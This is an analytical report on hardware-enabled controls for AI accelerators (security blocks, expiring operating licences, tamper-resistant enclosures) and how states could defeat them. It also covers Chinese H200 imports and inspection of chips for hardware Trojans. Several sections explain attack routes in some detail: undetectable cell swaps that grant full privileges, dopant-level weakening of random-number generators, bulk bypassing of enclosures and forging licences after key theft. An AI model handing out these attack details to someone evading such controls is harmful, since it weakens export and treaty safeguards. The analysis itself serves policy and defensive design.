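Even if Ansari is right, the design can accommodate blocks ten times as large. Ten thousand of them would need 4 billion transistors, or 5% of an H100. Honest buyers would notice the increase, since they would pay for it on every chip. A manufacturer could instead keep the area at 0.5% and fit 1,000 of the larger blocks. The attacker would then have to make 500 edits per chip (the second row of the table), which would still cost at least five times the covert project's budget (own arithmetic). Fewer, better-protected blocks look like the better choice against this adversary, unless editing becomes much cheaper.

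### Flaws that all the blocks share

The calculation of 50 million edits assumes that the attacker must defeat each block separately. But if the blocks are copies of one design, they share its mistakes. Suppose the signature circuit accepts a certain malformed licence. The attacker can send that licence to every block, so unlocking 10,000 blocks takes him no more work than unlocking one. If the design has a 5% chance of containing such a mistake, using ten times as many blocks leaves that chance at 5% (own example).

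The mistake could also lie outside the signature circuit. Every random-number generator might become predictable under some operating condition, and old licences would then work again. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness to prevent this. A programmer might also find a way to do useful work along a path through the chip that no block controls. Petrie suggests auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path. But an accelerator with 80 billion transistors has a great many paths, and the attacker has to find only one that the auditors missed.

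A block has only 40,000 transistors, so engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than a whole accelerator, though every protection they add gives them more to check. Petrie would also mix several block designs on the same chip, some with different cryptography, so that one mistake does not let an attacker unlock every block.

A mistake in the circuit would be unusually hard to correct. Petrie's design wires the check and the public key permanently into the chip, partly to prevent tampering after manufacture, but this also prevents the manufacturer from repairing them. A manufacturer might patch the same flaw in firmware within weeks, whereas wired blocks would keep it for as long as the chips ran. The regulator could require a corrected design for the next generation, but it would have to find and seize the chips already in an attacker's hands to stop them.

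## What changes when a state openly holds the chips?

A state acting openly has nothing left to hide, and this sets it apart from a covert private group more than its budget does. The state in the earlier specification has no fixed budget, but a rich private group could also spend several billion dollars.

A state that openly holds the chips can recruit without worrying about leaks, whereas the covert project had to keep its team small because every extra person might talk. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state in open breach of a treaty could put thousands of experts to work. Three thousand specialists at $200,000 each would cost $600 million a year, less than a tenth of what 100,000 chips would cost at the American B300 price (own arithmetic).

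A government can also take over privately owned chips and data centres, draft engineers from local chip companies and borrow those companies' equipment. Some states already have the failure-analysis laboratories that Ansari mentions, where specialists strip a chip's packaging, place probes on its wires and work out the design. Because a government could pool private holdings by decree, a regulator has to count every chip in the country, whoever bought it. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report from November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which date from 2023.

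Once the inspectors have left, the state can do all the work in one well-equipped building, without hiding the chips it ruins. It can keep going for years if it has to, although the chips steadily lose value.

### The deterrents that survive

Seals don't deter a state that has announced its breach, and whistleblowers and fines also lose most of their effect. A defector could still tell other governments which attack is close to working, but fear of defectors would no longer hold the project back. A foreign regulator can't collect a fine from a state that rejects its authority.

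*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that enforcement should be built into chips partly because ordinary deterrence fails against terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it. The paper's tamper-responsive enclosure could ruin a chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. This would deter a state acting openly as much as one acting covertly, because either would lose the computing power it was trying to gain.

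Licences that expire also remain effective against a state that openly holds the chips, but the state can choose when to break out. It can wait until every chip has a fresh licence and then expel the inspectors. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, a chip might have to install an approved firmware update every three months or stop working. A state with 100,000 chips would then have 9 million chip-days, enough to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run 78 times. With three-day licences, it would have 300,000 chip-days, enough for fewer than three such runs (own arithmetic, treating the chips as equal to DeepSeek's H800s). The parties could shorten the interval if they became suspicious, but a government already thinking of leaving would probably object.

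Other governments can also cut off the supply of new chips and impose sanctions. Losing supply hurts only a state that wants to keep buying, and sanctions work only if the state values the lost trade more than the computing power.

### Treaty verification and treaty enforcement

Whether a control must withstand open defiance depends on whether the treaty uses it for verification or enforcement. In verification, the chips only produce evidence that a state is keeping its promises. Petrie and Aarne treat the state as a covert adversary in this case, because a state that openly stops complying has already revealed what the other side needed to know. In enforcement, the chips block forbidden work. The state may still cheat in secret, but it may also openly break the treaty, and the control must then hold without help from inspectors.

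A state that cheats in secret has fewer options, because it still has to get past inspectors and foreign intelligence services. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one method, in which the government pretends that some chips have gone missing and moves them to a hidden data centre. The excuse is believable only if chips do sometimes go missing. Operating licences would help counter this, because the authoriser could refuse to renew them for the missing chips. A government that had really lost the chips would have little reason to object.

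Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforcement. When a state abandons a verification agreement, its rivals can drop their own restrictions at once. Under enforcement, the rivals' chips are locked too, so a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips would keep its lead until the others could unlock theirs. A stronger lock would make that lead last longer, and if changes to the rules needed the state's signature, it could refuse to sign. Enforcement's apparent advantage is that a state can't leave overnight. If it has its own chip factories, it can leave gradually by making accelerators without the controls, which gives the others time to react.

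Aarne and Petrie also model the decision to defect. Suppose a state values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and defecting first would give it a 75% chance of winning. They calculate that a 10% chance of catastrophe during the race could be enough to keep it in the agreement. With no risk of catastrophe, defecting would be worth 1.125 times the existing balance, so the state would leave. But if the lock gave rivals enough time to push its chance of winning below two-thirds, the state would do better to stay (own arithmetic, counting defeat as zero). The inputs are guesses, and Aarne and Petrie call the model simplistic, but it explains why a lock that only delays a state could still deter it.

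### Can a state unlock chips in bulk?

From the beginning, designers hoped their controls would withstand states. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wanted chips that could resist tampering even by state-level adversaries, but they were unsure how secure engineers could make them. In the 2025 version, they still expected that early hardware might have to compromise on tamper resistance.

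Ansari thinks editing chips by the thousand would cost too much even for a state. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They think a state that found a weakness in the hardware could set up a systematic process for disabling the control on many chips. They say the scale of that process would depend on success rates, costs and equipment, but they don't give figures for any of these.

How many chips a state would have left depends heavily on the design. With Petrie's thousands of security blocks, a state that started with 100,000 chips would have only about 670 left, based on the earlier estimate of circuit edits (own arithmetic).

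The flexible guarantee design instead puts the control in one processor inside one enclosure, which Ansari himself calls a single point of failure. Suppose a state holds 100,000 identical chips, a trained technician needs two days to open an enclosure and bypass the processor, and half the chips survive (own figures). A thousand technicians would get through the stock in 200 working days and leave the state with 50,000 usable chips. Nobody knows whether two days is realistic, because nobody has built the enclosure. But electronics factories already organise delicate, repetitive work on this scale, and a state with that many chips would have good reason to turn a laboratory method into a production line.

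A large staff may help even more in the search for one flaw that opens every chip. Suppose such a flaw exists and each team of 20 has a 2% chance of finding it within a year. The covert project's 100 people could form five teams, with about a 10% chance between them. The state's 3,000 could form 150 teams, with about a 95% chance (own figures, assuming the teams search independently). If the flaw doesn't exist, the extra teams achieve nothing. Ansari worries more about a state that hides a flaw in the chips during manufacture.

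The state can also do this research in secret before it breaks out, which leaves other governments less time to respond. If a test laboratory estimated that the lock would hold for two years, but 18 months of that was research the state had already done, other governments would have only six months.

### How much is a delay worth?

No designer can promise that a lock will hold forever against a state, so the best measure of its success is how long it holds.

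Suppose a state breaks out with 100,000 locked H200s and no other accelerators, and its factories make 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in the first year. The 160,000 figure is the number that DeepSeek alone plans to install in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. It stands in for Huawei's total output, which is uncertain.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the H200 as four times as fast as the 950DT in FP8, a low-precision arithmetic used in training, so 160,000 Ascends equal 40,000 H200s on paper. Huawei plans a new generation every year, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), and says each will roughly double the computing power of the last. The example therefore doubles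 the computing power of domestic output in the second year but keeps the number of chips the same. Meanwhile, the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Petrie and Aarne cite.

| Time the stock stays locked | Stock's share of all installed Nvidia computing power, compared with the first day | Domestic output in that time, in H200 equivalents | State's computing power after unlocking, compared with domestic chips alone |
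|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 66% | 20,000 | 6 times |
| 12 months | 43% | 40,000 | 3.5 times |
| 24 months | 19% | 120,000 | 1.8 times |

(Own arithmetic. It assumes that the attack ruins no chips and that the state uses all of its domestic output.)

After six months, the locked stock would still be by far the state's largest source of computing power, so a lock that held only that long would be useful only if other governments could do something decisive in that time. After two years, unlocking the stock would still nearly double the state's computing power, but the stock's size relative to the world's other Nvidia chips would be less than a fifth of what it had been. If the attack also ruined half of the stock, unlocking the rest would add only about 40% to the state's computing power.

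The results depend on uncertain inputs. Nvidia's headline speeds often include a shortcut for sparse data that doubles the stated speed. If an H200 is worth two Ascends rather than four, unlocking the stock after two years multiplies the state's computing power by 1.4 instead of 1.8. If domestic output doesn't grow, the multiple rises from 1.8 to 2.25. A state that already had many chips of its own would gain less in every row. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", each a system of many linked chips, using its older Ascend 910C.

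### Would China need to unlock American chips?

China makes its own accelerators and could also buy American ones in 2026, so it offers some evidence of what such a state wants. In January, BIS began reviewing export licences for the H200 case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use.

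Beijing turned out to be a larger obstacle to H200 deliveries than Washington. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible. In August the Chinese government let some H200s in under its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

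By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them without explanation. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

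At the four-to-one ratio, the chips in Hong Kong equal 2.4 million Ascend 950DTs, 15 times the number DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia (own arithmetic). The Hong Kong chips have no operating licence to defeat. If Beijing holds back chips that nobody can switch off remotely, it is unlikely to welcome chips that a foreign authoriser can switch off. The Chinese state might then never attack an operating licence, because it would hold few of the locked chips.

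But Hong Kong is Chinese territory, and if the government changed its mind, it could move the chips to mainland data centres at short notice. If the chips were locked, the control would determine whether China gained 600,000 more accelerators immediately or after a long delay.

Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips. Leading companies, including DeepSeek, train their models on them and use domestic chips mainly to run finished models, according to Inc. Russia. It also reports that Huawei raised the price of its 950DT by 60% because of component shortages. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that the company couldn't meet demand within China. He also said that, by Huawei's estimate, Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures. Most H200s are stuck in Hong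 Kong, so Huawei may have outsold Nvidia without enormous sales.

An operating licence would therefore matter to China while domestic chips remain scarce and weak at training. That period could end before locked chips arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that locked chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035 (own arithmetic). Huawei plans to release the Ascend 980 in 2029. In Tom's Hardware's comparison, it is almost twice as fast as Nvidia's H200 in FP8, but less than half as fast as the R200, which Nvidia scheduled for late 2026. Huawei would also need enough of these chips, and SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, has had trouble expanding production.

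Locks might even push a rival to develop its own chips sooner. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study in which overly strict export controls backfire in this way, and a foreign off-switch would give the rival another reason to hurry. Washington also can't put much pressure on Beijing by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing already turns away.

The control would matter much more to a state that makes no accelerators. In the example, such a state would lose a month's use of 100,000 chips for every month of delay. If foreign suppliers cut it off, it would also have no replacements, so it would have to unlock the chips it already held or do without.

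## What if the adversary designed or made the chip?

A state that imports all its accelerators can attack a control only once the chips arrive. China could start much earlier if a treaty covered Huawei's accelerators as well as Nvidia's, because Chinese companies would design and manufacture the circuits meant to restrain the Chinese state. Other governments would then have to guard against supply-chain compromise, a hidden change made to a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. Engineers call a malicious change to the circuit itself a hardware Trojan.

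Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues knew of no reports of a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory when they wrote *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study funded by Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency. That is weak reassurance, because a successful Trojan would also go unreported.

### From the specification to the keys

Few companies make a chip alone. A chip company writes a specification, describes the logic in code and buys some ready-made blocks from other firms. The company, or a design house it hires, then turns the code into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. A factory prints the layout onto silicon through patterned plates called masks. Another firm may package the chip, and someone loads its secret keys.

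| Stage | Who has access | How someone could weaken a licence check | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The companies or governments that agree on the design | Ask for random numbers that are easier to predict than they look | Independent review; mathematical proofs about the design |
| Third-party blocks | The vendor of each block | Hide an input that always passes the check | Code review and automated proofs |
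| Layout | The design house and its software suppliers | Leave a path that avoids the check | Comparing the layout with the code |
| Masks | Mask makers, factory staff, anyone who intercepts the files | Swap one logic gate for another | Comparing finished chips with the layout |
| Fabrication | Factory staff | Alter the chemistry of a few transistors | Specialised microscopy; electrical tests |
| Packaging | The assembly company | Add a component or substitute a chip | X-ray images of the package |
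| Loading of keys | The manufacturer or a contractor | Keep a copy of the secret keys | Supervision of the facility |

(The examples of tampering are illustrations.)

Many of these checks compare the product of one stage with the product of an earlier one, so they miss any problem already present in the earlier product. If the design house adds a bypass to the layout, the chip can match the layout perfectly under a microscope and still contain the bypass.

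Stolen keys are a different problem because copying a key leaves no mark on the chip. For attestation, a copied key would be as bad as one extracted in a laboratory, and much cheaper to get. Petrie's main licence check avoids the problem by storing only a public key, fixed in the wiring. An inspector can read that key from the layout and compare it with the authoriser's.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates the threat of a Trojan from 0 to 10. The threat scores 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that integrates the blocks all conspire. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The scores are judgements and show only an order of severity, but they suggest that the worst case is a state whose companies control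 every stage. China is close to that position with Huawei's chips, but it would probably need an insider at one of the American or Taiwanese firms to put a Trojan in Nvidia's.

The designer ranks above the manufacturer partly because it knows which inputs could trigger a Trojan but are too rare to come up in ordinary tests. The ranking also rests on the claim that a manufacturer has to add circuitry, which an inspector could notice. Several experiments cast doubt on that claim.

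### Trojans that add little or nothing

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker and colleagues (2013) showed that a factory could alter a circuit without adding gates or wires or changing its visible layout. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. By changing the dopants in a few transistors, a factory could fix their outputs. The researchers applied this to the design of Intel's random-number generator and cut the real randomness in its 128-bit output to 32 bits. The weakened generator still passed its built-in test.

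The same change would be serious for Petrie's operating licences, which rely on every 128-bit nonce being new. 32 bits of randomness would allow only about 4.3 billion different nonces. An owner with 10,000 chips and 10,000 security blocks on each would collect 100 million signed licences at every renewal. After about 30 renewals, the owner would hold valid licences for half of the possible nonces and could start reusing old licences (own arithmetic, assuming that every block draws from the same set of nonces).

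Yang and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, built a Trojan into a working processor. It was about the size of one logic gate and included a tiny capacitor that stored a little charge each time a nearby wire switched. Only an unusual run of activity could fill the capacitor, so ordinary testing was very unlikely to trigger the Trojan. Once triggered, it gave the attacker's program full privileges. As a defence, *T-TER* (2019) proposes laying out the chip's wires so that tampering near the sensitive ones leaves evidence.

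Both Trojans are proofs of concept by university researchers who chose their own targets. They show that a small change can defeat a security circuit, but not how often an inspector looking for such changes would find one.

### Thirty-seven of forty

Puschner and colleagues tested that in 2023. They had four chips, from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations, and the original design files. They couldn't plant Trojans in finished chips, so a "red team" altered the design files, which created the same kind of mismatch. A "blue team" photographed the chips with an electron microscope and searched for differences without knowing what had changed or where. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of circuits.

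In 24 of the 40 changes, the red team had replaced one standard cell with another. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that engineers assemble into a chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, using a new method that compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell.

| Generation | Replaced cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Pairs of cells with identical patterns |
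|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 | 5 |

The 2026 method found every replaced cell. However, the last column counts pairs of cells that do different things but have exactly the same pattern of connections. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. The red team in 2023 hadn't looked for such pairs. An attacker who did could make a swap that this kind of image could not reveal, no matter how clean the chip or how sharp the image.

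Dorschel and colleagues then designed two such attacks on a small open-source processor. Swapping three cells in the 65-nanometre version, or two in the 28-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They tested the altered designs only in simulation. The swaps needed no extra circuitry or new wiring, and one person with access to the files could make them. The manufacturer is therefore a more dangerous adversary than Rekhi and colleagues' scores suggest. Crude versions of the attack would still be easy to catch, because a processor that doesn't enforce its privilege rules fails as soon as someone tests them.

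The remedy adds little area or power use if the designer applies it early. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs from the design, the chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still use the barred cells, but they would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design.

### From two square millimetres to an accelerator

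Neither study covers the process generations used for AI chips. The H100 is made with a process that its manufacturer calls 4-nanometre, several generations after 28-nanometre. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as they shrink, but they base this prediction on four chips, and most of the change in their data comes in the single step from 40 to 28 nanometres.

The size of an AI chip is a further obstacle. Puschner and colleagues inspected about two square millimetres of chip, according to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. The 2023 method raised roughly one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. If half of the H100's 80 billion transistors are in standard cells of ten transistors each, the same rate would give about 1.3 million false alarms for a human to check. Checking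 only Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would give about 13,000 false alarms, or one or two per block (own arithmetic and assumptions).

Having many blocks also makes tampering easier to detect. To defeat the control by altering blocks, a manufacturer would have to alter at least half of them. If an inspector could recognise an altered block every time, examining ten random blocks on one chip would catch the manufacturer with 99.9% probability (own arithmetic). But the manufacturer could leave the blocks alone and change the logic around them so that useful work bypassed the check. To rule that out, the inspector has to examine the rest of the chip.

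### How many chips must an inspector destroy?

Imaging at this level of detail destroys the chip, so nobody can inspect every chip in a shipment. Suppose someone has altered a fraction f of the chips, and imaging an altered chip reveals the change with probability d. A randomly chosen sample exposes the change with probability f × d, and n samples expose it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f·d)<sup>n</sup>

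If 1% of the chips are altered and imaging always detects the alteration, an inspector who samples 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The table shows how many samples the inspector needs for the same chance in other cases.

| Share of chips altered | d = 100% | d = 50% | d = 10% | d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
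| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

(Own arithmetic, for a large shipment.)

An attacker who changes the layout or the masks usually changes the whole run, because one set of masks prints every chip. The inspector then needs very few samples, unless the change is hard to see. To alter only 1% of the chips, the attacker would have to make a second set of masks, process separate wafers and mix the altered chips into the shipment, which would involve more people and leave more records. Few attackers would do this if they could instead make a change that inspectors were unlikely to recognise.

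The formula overstates the chance of detecting such changes because it treats each sample as an independent chance to find them. That is right when dust or a scratch hides the change, since the next chip will have its dust somewhere else. But if the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, no chip's image will reveal the swap, so d is zero and the inspector could destroy the entire shipment without finding anything. A government that has the money for 300 samples should therefore consider spending part of it on a different test, such as the microscopy that makes dopants visible, even if it can afford to test only a few chips or a small part of each that way.

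A discovery may also be hard to interpret, because the manufacturer can say that an odd-looking cell is a defect, and sometimes it will be right. That explanation is much less plausible when the same altered cell appears at the same place on several chips.

### A flaw that everyone agreed to

Imaging can't find a flaw in the design, because the chip and the reference both contain it. Suppose the parties to a treaty agree on a random-number generator, and only one of them knows that its output is predictable. If the factory builds it as designed, every sample will match the layout, and the inspectors will report that the chip is what the parties agreed to. Weakened cryptographic standards work the same way.

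The imaging studies do not cover an adversary who designed the chip. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is free of backdoors when it leaves the design house, and Sisejkovic and colleagues leave out flaws in the specification. Both choices are sensible for a company that trusts its own engineers but not its factory. For a treaty, however, they exclude the insider whom Rekhi and colleagues consider most dangerous, so a government that relied on imaging alone could check the manufacturer but would still have to trust the designer.

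### The buyer's fear

A buyer of American chips has the same problem in reverse, since the exporting state has influence over the company that designed them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish any flaw found in an H20.

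Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches, because criminals and hostile states could also exploit a deliberate weakness. He distinguished such hardware features from optional software that the customer controls.

Nvidia has since weakened that distinction by deciding to require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. Meanwhile, China has become less willing to buy Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and by late 2026 Beijing was holding back the H200s in Hong Kong. These decisions also protect Huawei from competition, so they are poor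 evidence of how seriously Chinese officials take the risk of a backdoor.

Nvidia's denial is hard for China to verify. Nvidia's designs are trade secrets, so a Chinese laboratory that photographed an H20 would have no trustworthy layout to compare it with. The laboratory could run programs to try to provoke hidden behaviour, and *COVERT* (2026) proposes a statistical method of this kind for off-the-shelf hardware. But if the laboratory found nothing, it might have missed the trigger. A public law requiring an off-switch would make the suspicion harder to dispel, since Nvidia could no longer say that its chips have no off-switch.

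### Shutting down lawful chips

An exporting state could misuse an off-switch without a hidden backdoor, by refusing to renew licences during a trade dispute. Every licensed chip in the buyer's country would then stop when its allowance ran out, including those in banks and hospitals. Petrie's security blocks can stop a stranger from shutting down a legitimate owner's chips, but they can't stop the authoriser from refusing a licence without a good reason.

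Short licences limit what a state can do after breaking a treaty, but they make this risk worse. If each licence lasts three days, an honest buyer has at most three days to resolve a dispute.

Sharing the decision among several countries would help. Petrie and Aarne propose that their guarantee system accept a rule change only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it, and the same principle could apply to licences. Suppose five countries, including the exporter and the buyer, each hold a vote, and any three can renew a licence (own example). The exporter could shut down the buyer's chips only if two others also refused to renew, and the buyer would need two allies to keep its chips running against the exporter's wishes. The negotiations would then be about which five countries hold the votes.

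Shared control protects the buyer only if the chip has no second, secret way to receive a shutdown command. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that the system have no hidden surveillance or control, and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders escape the rules. They also require that third parties be able to verify the system.

### Open designs and joint audits

To make that verification possible, Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee system's designs to be open. An accelerator maker is unlikely to publish its whole chip, so they suggest putting the guarantee processor in a dedicated block that the maker can open to auditors. An auditor could check that block thoroughly, but would still have to trust the secret circuitry around it.

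Making a chip easy to audit conflicts with the best defence against its owner. Petrie and Aarne note that spreading controls deeply through an accelerator makes them harder for an attacker to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are therefore a good choice if the maker is honest and the owner is not. A buyer who suspects the maker can more easily accept one separate block, even though it gives a dishonest owner a single target.

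Publishing a chip's design also makes sabotage in the factory easier. An employee who wants to swap two cells would otherwise have to work out which cells matter. The risk is probably worth taking, because a treaty partner that can't read the design has no way to find a flaw the designer put there. But finished chips need more inspection if their design is public.

Joint audits could supply that inspection. Each side would send samples to its own laboratory, so that a corrupt laboratory could not clear the chips alone. Choosing the samples matters as much as examining them, because a supplier that chooses them will send clean ones, and a supplier that knows the choice in advance can keep altered chips out of the way. The two sides could each contribute a secret random number, reveal both after delivery and use the sum to pick serial numbers, so that neither could steer the result. They should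 also sample the chips held by the suspected state rather than the maker's whole output, because a maker that wanted to help one government would send the altered chips there.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend a cheaper first layer of protection: signed design files, strict limits on who can open them, and a record of every change. These precautions help against a lone employee or an outsider who intercepts the files, but they do little against a state that controls the company keeping the records.

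### Verification without a chip that both sides trust

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into making advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He says each state should distrust any digital chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

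His alternative lets each state rely on its own hardware:

1. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers.
2. A simple device turns the copy into hashes, short fingerprints that conceal the data but would no longer match if someone altered it.
3. The inspecting state receives the hashes, while the state that owns the data centre keeps the data.
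4. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data into an isolated facility that contains computers from both states.
5. Each state's computers repeat the AI work and check it against the hashes and the agreed rules. A result leaves the facility only if they agree.

In case the inspecting state's device is leaking secrets along with the hashes, a second splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends. The owner recalculates the hashes to confirm that they contain nothing else, and passes the signal through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light. Both states need to inspect only the parts without digital logic, such as the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, and a part as simple as a glass fibre can't hide a Trojan.

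Under this scheme, an adversary gains much less by compromising the supply chain. If China hid a flaw in its own computers, the American ones would still produce the right answer, and the disagreement would start an investigation. To avoid this, China would also have to corrupt the American computers so that they gave the same wrong answer.

But the scheme needs two states that can each make computers they trust. Both the United States and China have factories for the simple chips that compare hashes. Repeating AI work takes powerful processors, though, which Cankaya would have small trusted devices supervise. A state without chip factories would have to trust chips made in another country. The data centre also needs continuous physical monitoring to stop the owner from running a cable around the splitter. A faulty component could also look like cheating. Cankaya presents the design as a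 draft for experts to criticise and says its threat model is underdeveloped.

He also assumes a covert adversary. The taps monitor only the data centres the owner has declared, so the inspecting state would still have to search for hidden ones. Because the scheme puts no lock on the chips, a state that expelled the inspectors could keep using them all.

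## What if the adversary can break the cryptography or steal the keys?

An owner who can sign his own operating licences can evade the control without opening a chip or corrupting a factory. Petrie's main design assumes that nobody can derive the secret authorisation key from the public key in each security block.

Petrie chose elliptic-curve signatures. To recover the secret key, an attacker would have to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which means finding how many times one must add a known point on a curve to itself to reach a second known point. The best known method on ordinary computers takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps at the common key size of 256 bits.

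Forging a licence is a class break, because every block that trusts the same public key will accept the forger's signatures. The attack destroys no chips, and putting 10,000 blocks on each chip instead of one gives no extra protection against it.

Careless signing can also expose the key. Each elliptic-curve signature needs a new secret number, and anyone who sees two signatures made with the same number can calculate the signing key. In December 2010 the hacking group fail0verflow showed that Sony had made this mistake when signing PlayStation 3 software. Even a slight bias in the numbers can expose the key if the attacker has many signatures, and the owner of 10,000 of Petrie's chips would collect 100 million signatures at every renewal. Modern signing software can avoid the problem by calculating the number from the message and the key.

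### What states have known before the public

Petrie assumes that a state may know of cryptographic weaknesses that it has kept secret. History gives some support for this.

In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which finds a cipher's key by comparing how it encrypts pairs of slightly different messages. DES resisted the method surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that the team had known about the method since 1974 and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

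The NSA knew an important technique about 16 years before the public did. But IBM, a private company, knew it too, so a designer can't assume that only states hold such secrets. IBM also used the knowledge to strengthen the cipher, so the case doesn't show a state secretly reading messages that everyone else thought safe.

Flame is a closer parallel to a forged licence. Researchers found this spying program in 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate, so Windows computers accepted the program as a genuine update. The forgery exploited MD5, a function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint for signing. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens found that Flame's makers had used a previously unpublished variant of the attack. The Washington Post reported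 that the United States and Israel had developed Flame.

The Flame malware shows that a well-resourced team can turn unpublished cryptanalysis into a working forgery. But the signature it forged used MD5, which outside experts already knew was weak. Researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004, and others had forged a certificate in 2008 with a method similar to Flame's. Flame is therefore not evidence that such a team can forge signatures that outside experts still trust. Microsoft could have prevented the attack by retiring MD5 in time, but a chipmaker can't retire an algorithm it has wired into chips already sold.

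In 2006 the American standards institute NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator whose output depended on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret relation between them and use it to predict later output from a small sample. Press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, said the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST dropped the generator the following year. The case is good evidence that a state will try to put a flaw into a shared standard. It is not evidence that the state's mathematics is better than everyone else's, because outsiders spotted the problem within about a year. Some products kept using the generator for years after that.

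Predicting a security block's random numbers would not help an owner much, because he would still need the authoriser to sign them. A generator like Dual_EC_DRBG would do more damage if the authoriser used it to create its key, because a state that knew the secret relation might be able to reproduce the key.

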